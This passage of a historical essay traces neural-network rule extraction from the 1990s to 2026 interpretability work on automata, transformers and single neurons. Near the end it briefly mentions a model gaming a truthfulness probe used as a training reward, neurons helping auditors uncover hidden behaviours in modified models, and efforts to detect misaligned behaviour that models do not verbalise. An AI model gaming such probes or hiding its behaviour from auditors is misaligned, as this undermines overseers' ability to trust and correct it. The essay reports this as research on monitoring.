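Psychologists' methods hardly appear in these surveys. The 1995 scheme has no category for cluster trees, which are neither rules nor automata. Craven and Shavlik mention clustering activations only as a step towards automata. Jacobsson treats cluster analysis as a forerunner of extraction, lists it with Hinton diagrams and other tools left out of the review for lack of space, and adds that someone should survey them. The surveys therefore offer no guidance on when a cluster tree or a plot explains a network better than rules do.

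The surveys also lack tests with human readers. Andrews and colleagues knew from expert systems that a list of rules may explain very little. Critics had found such explanations rigid, repetitive and full of references to internal calculations. Andrews and colleagues still measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. Craven and Shavlik considered the number of conditions a good indicator of comprehensibility. Jacobsson found no direct evaluation of comprehensibility for recurrent networks.

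A rule's size can be a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. Towell and Shavlik's rule for the site at position −10 has ten conditions and the equivalent list, "CAT, CAA or TAT", has nine, but most people would find the list far easier.

A simple, direct test would have been to show people the extracted rules, ask them to predict the network's answers for new cases, and record their mistakes and the time they took. Two decades into the research, *Quo vadis?* by Diederich, Tickle and Geva still listed a lack of evaluation techniques among the obstacles to practical rule extraction.

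## Decline and partial return, 2000 to 2026

Rule extraction declined in the 2000s, while networks were still small. Many machine-learning researchers turned to other methods, such as support vector machines, and fewer people had a network they wanted explained. Craven and Shavlik had already complained in 1999 that extraction had less impact than it deserved. When networks became popular again after 2012, they were too large for the old methods.

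### What the publication counts can show

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, collected 89 papers presenting 81 distinct methods of extracting rules. The earliest method they found dates from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then the number fell, and it has recently risen again. They suggest that reduced interest in neural networks may explain the fall.

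The review counts 89 papers in 36 years, or about two and a half a year, so a few more or fewer can look like a trend. It leaves out fuzzy rules and recurrent networks, so a researcher who moved from ordinary rules to either of these would drop out of the count. It also leaves out papers that only apply an existing method, so the count could miss many papers that used a successful one.

The counts are therefore evidence that researchers invented fewer methods of one kind. Jacobsson's 2005 finding that the most widely used method for recurrent networks was still the oldest also supports this. The recent rise is harder to interpret because machine learning as a whole has grown enormously, so rule extraction could be the subject of more papers than before and still be a smaller part of the field.

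### Why rules did not return with deep networks

Mueller and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to network size. As networks grew, they encoded more rules, until nobody could read the extracted rules. Growth in size explains the decline after 2012 better than the decline before it. AlexNet, which they call the first large-scale pre-trained network, appeared in 2012, more than a decade after the number of new methods had begun to fall.

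Depth was a particular problem for methods that write rules for each unit and then combine them. Suppose every unit needs three rules with two conditions each, and each condition refers to a unit in the layer below. A unit in the first hidden layer has three rules about the inputs. A unit in the second has 3 × 3² = 27, because each condition can be met in three ways. A unit in the third has 3 × 27² = 2,187, and one in the fourth has more than 14 million. A program can delete redundant and contradictory rules, but it has to process them first. The running time of DeepRED, a method that fits decision trees to the units of a deep network, can grow exponentially with the number of layers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a later program designed to avoid this.

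Even a short rule may be useless if its conditions refer to individual pixels, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. The rules for promoters were readable because each input was a letter of DNA at a known position.

According to Mueller and colleagues, each research group once built its own networks, but after 2012 many groups studied the same few large ones, which did not suit extraction methods that required special training.

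Researchers turned to methods that explain less but run quickly. Saliency maps show which pixels affect an answer most, often using the same derivatives that Guo and Uhrig had calculated for a power plant. Programs such as LIME explain one decision at a time by generating similar cases, obtaining the network's answers and fitting a simple model to them, much as TREPAN did for a whole network. Only three of the 81 methods in the 2023 review explain single decisions, so the review's counts largely exclude this shift.

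Another popular method was the probe, a classifier trained to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Mueller and colleagues object that probes lack consistent baselines and that researchers often did not check whether the network itself uses the property. Bullinaria had run into the same problem in the 1990s, when discriminant analysis separated random groups of words as perfectly as real ones.

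From about 2017, researchers increasingly changed activations and watched what happened to the output. Mueller and colleagues define the effect of a component z, for an input x and some measure m of the output, as

effect = m(x, with z at its normal value) − m(x, with z set to another value)

They treat this approach as later than the work of the 1990s. But if m is the error and the other value is 0, the formula gives Mozer and Smolensky's 1989 relevance measure with the sign reversed. Using the formula to explain large networks, rather than to trim small ones, was new.

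### Automata from questions instead of clusters

Research on extracting automata continues the work of the 1990s most directly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built on the method of Omlin and Giles in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, but did not fix in advance how the activations were divided.

They used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, and used the trained network to answer its membership queries about single strings. L* also makes equivalence queries, each of which proposes a complete automaton. The reply is either agreement or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network differ.

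The network that accepts strings without 00 can serve as an example again. L* first tries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The counterexample 00 refutes this. L* then also tests what happens when another 0 follows each string:

| String so far | Accepted as it is | Accepted with a 0 added |
|---|---|---|
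| empty, 1 or 01 | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 00, 000 or 001 | no | no |

The three different rows give three states, and the automaton is now correct. Strings belong to the same state if the network treats all their tested continuations alike, regardless of the distance between their activations.

Counterexamples are hard to find because nobody can test every string. To find them, Weiss and colleagues maintained a second automaton, built by Omlin and Giles's search over a very coarse division of the activations. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran it through the network. If the network contradicted the L* automaton, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the division was too coarse and had put activations that lead to different later outputs into one cell, which was Kolen's objection to extraction. A classifier then split the cell. The first split is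 larger, but each later one adds only one cell, whereas dividing the range of each of 50 hidden units into two equal intervals would create more than 10¹⁵ cells from the start.

They trained a network with two layers of 100 hidden units on each of Tomita's seven languages and recovered every correct automaton in under two seconds. They also recovered the exact language from 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. When they tried Omlin and Giles's method with two intervals per unit, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds on any of the networks, and the unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states.

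The counterexamples were useful in themselves. One network, trained to recognise balanced brackets, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but Weiss and colleagues found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Another, trained to recognise a simple format for email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

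L* did not extract a useful automaton from the email network, however. After 178 seconds it had produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing. L* tolerates no noise, so it keeps adding states to account for a network's irregular errors. Clustering also remains in use. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) lists several recent methods based on it alongside those based on L*.

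### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which have no recurrent state. At each step, a transformer can draw directly on all the earlier symbols instead of carrying a summary of them forward. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) nevertheless applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers, using the activations just before the output layer as the state. A Moore machine is an automaton that attaches a label to each state, such as the list of symbols that may come next.

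One study trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven simple languages, with three runs for each language, and tested them on strings of 100 symbols. For five of the languages, it extracted the correct machine in every run.

The main failure was on parity, a task in which the network has to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd. On average, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. On the last ten positions of the long strings they were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet in two of the three runs the extraction returned the correct parity machine. On average, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 50% of those positions. The search for counterexamples had presumably stopped at short strings, which the transformers handled correctly. A reader who saw only one of the correct machines would conclude that the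 transformer could track parity in strings of any length.

In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene used extraction to explain a failure in transformers trained only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of all strings of 1s, the training data contain no 0s, so the network can't learn that any string containing a 0 is invalid. The extracted machine lacked the state for rejected strings and matched the network on every test position. A score that other researchers commonly use can miss this mistake because it stops checking a string at the first symbol the network marks as invalid. For a language of nested brackets, though, all three extractions ran out of time and produced machines that matched the network on 62% of positions.

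Finite automata can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so some researchers extract more powerful grammars. An earlier method of this kind assumed that the network rejects every badly nested string, and never tested it on one. To measure what this assumption missed, da Silva and Yovine (2026) ran the network on such strings in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. For one transformer trained on brackets, their method produced an automaton with 53 states, while the earlier method produced one with only two because it left out the strings on which the network made errors.

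They replaced the search through a network's activations with random tests, so their method works on any program that answers yes or no. For the i-th automaton proposed, the number of tests is

n = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposed automaton needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The chance of ever accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of cases is at most 5%. The guarantee only covers cases drawn the same way as the tests, so it offers little protection against rare errors, such as errors on very deeply nested inputs.

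### Are single neurons readable after all?

The theory of distributed representation gave researchers in the 1980s and 1990s good reason to doubt that single hidden units represented single concepts, and NETtalk seemed to support the theory. The idea still appears in research on language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite Smolensky's 1986 work for the point that concepts need not correspond to individual neurons, as hidden units are now usually called.

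Under the modern hypothesis of superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting individual neurons and instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues found that the neurons were already just as sparse.

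In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread its main evidence. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. He had found almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer readable. When he retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret at least 99% of them.

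Cammarata examined the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Functions that look unrelated may have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

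In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with experiments on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time.

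This is close to the test of comprehensibility that the surveys of the 1990s lacked, with a language model in place of a human reader. But random text makes the test fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any description that mentions the state will pass. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations word by word. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

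*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In a transformer, the neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed set of outgoing weights, which is much the same product that Sanger studied in 1989. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it added the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

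Their results on facts fit the older view better. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This evidence supports Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's claim that an item isn't stored in a single place. It gives less support to their claim that each unit helps store many unrelated items. The 2026 studies don't settle what NETtalk's 80 units were doing, because they examined far larger networks trained on far more data.

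Critics dispute how much of a model the new results explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model, in which only selected groups of neurons run at each step. The post repeats the measurement on 23 models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each word or part of a word and the largest needed 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the original study. The share fell as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so anyone following a single prediction would have far more neurons to read in the larger model.

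*Media Monitor* also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because researchers can know what nearly every part of a model responds to without knowing how the parts produce its behaviour. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps, expecting superposition in the channel that carries information between a transformer's layers, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons.

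### Gains in performance, 2025 and 2026

The readable neurons in Cammarata's retrained image network were a side effect of changes in architecture that engineers had devised to help deep networks learn. Although readability and performance may appear to have improved together, Wermter had hoped that making networks readable would help improve their performance, not the other way round.

The clearest measured gain is in a system extracted from a network. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) name the work of Giles and colleagues and of Omlin and Giles as the inspiration for *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. They wanted transducers that turn a word and a list of grammatical features into the right form, such as "run" into "runs". Transducers need less computing power than networks, which is why phone keyboards still use them, but an expert may take 40 hours to write one.

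Ginn and colleagues took the correspondence between hidden states and automaton states as a guide and changed the training of an Elman network to strengthen it. The network learned to predict every output symbol instead of giving one verdict on the whole string. They also penalised weights that magnify small differences between hidden states. They then clustered the states with k-means and split any cluster whose members led to conflicting transitions. These are some of the results on new words, compared with transducers written by people and with the better of two standard learning programs:

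| Language | Written by people | Standard program | Extracted from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajik | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Cebuano | 86.5% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Zulu | 83.3% | 0.0% | 69.2% |
| Tagalog | 77.8% | 1.9% | 38.3% |
| Swahili | 100.0% | 56.9% | 52.6% |

The extracted transducers beat the standard programs for nearly every language, though Swahili was one exception. They did less well at turning spelling into sounds, where the right output often depends on later letters. Ginn and colleagues improved the transducer by changing the network's training to make extraction easier, but the comparison doesn't show that the network itself became more accurate.

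In February 2026 Goodfire published work that tried to improve a model directly, using interpretability to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire researchers discuss a method that uses probes of a model's activations in reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some answers over others. The podcast's description calls the method a proof of concept. The model could learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Crediting any improvement to interpretability would also require a comparison with the same training under a reward based only on the model's text.

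In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' outputs to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons need no extra training or labels, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

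*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into understandable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer.
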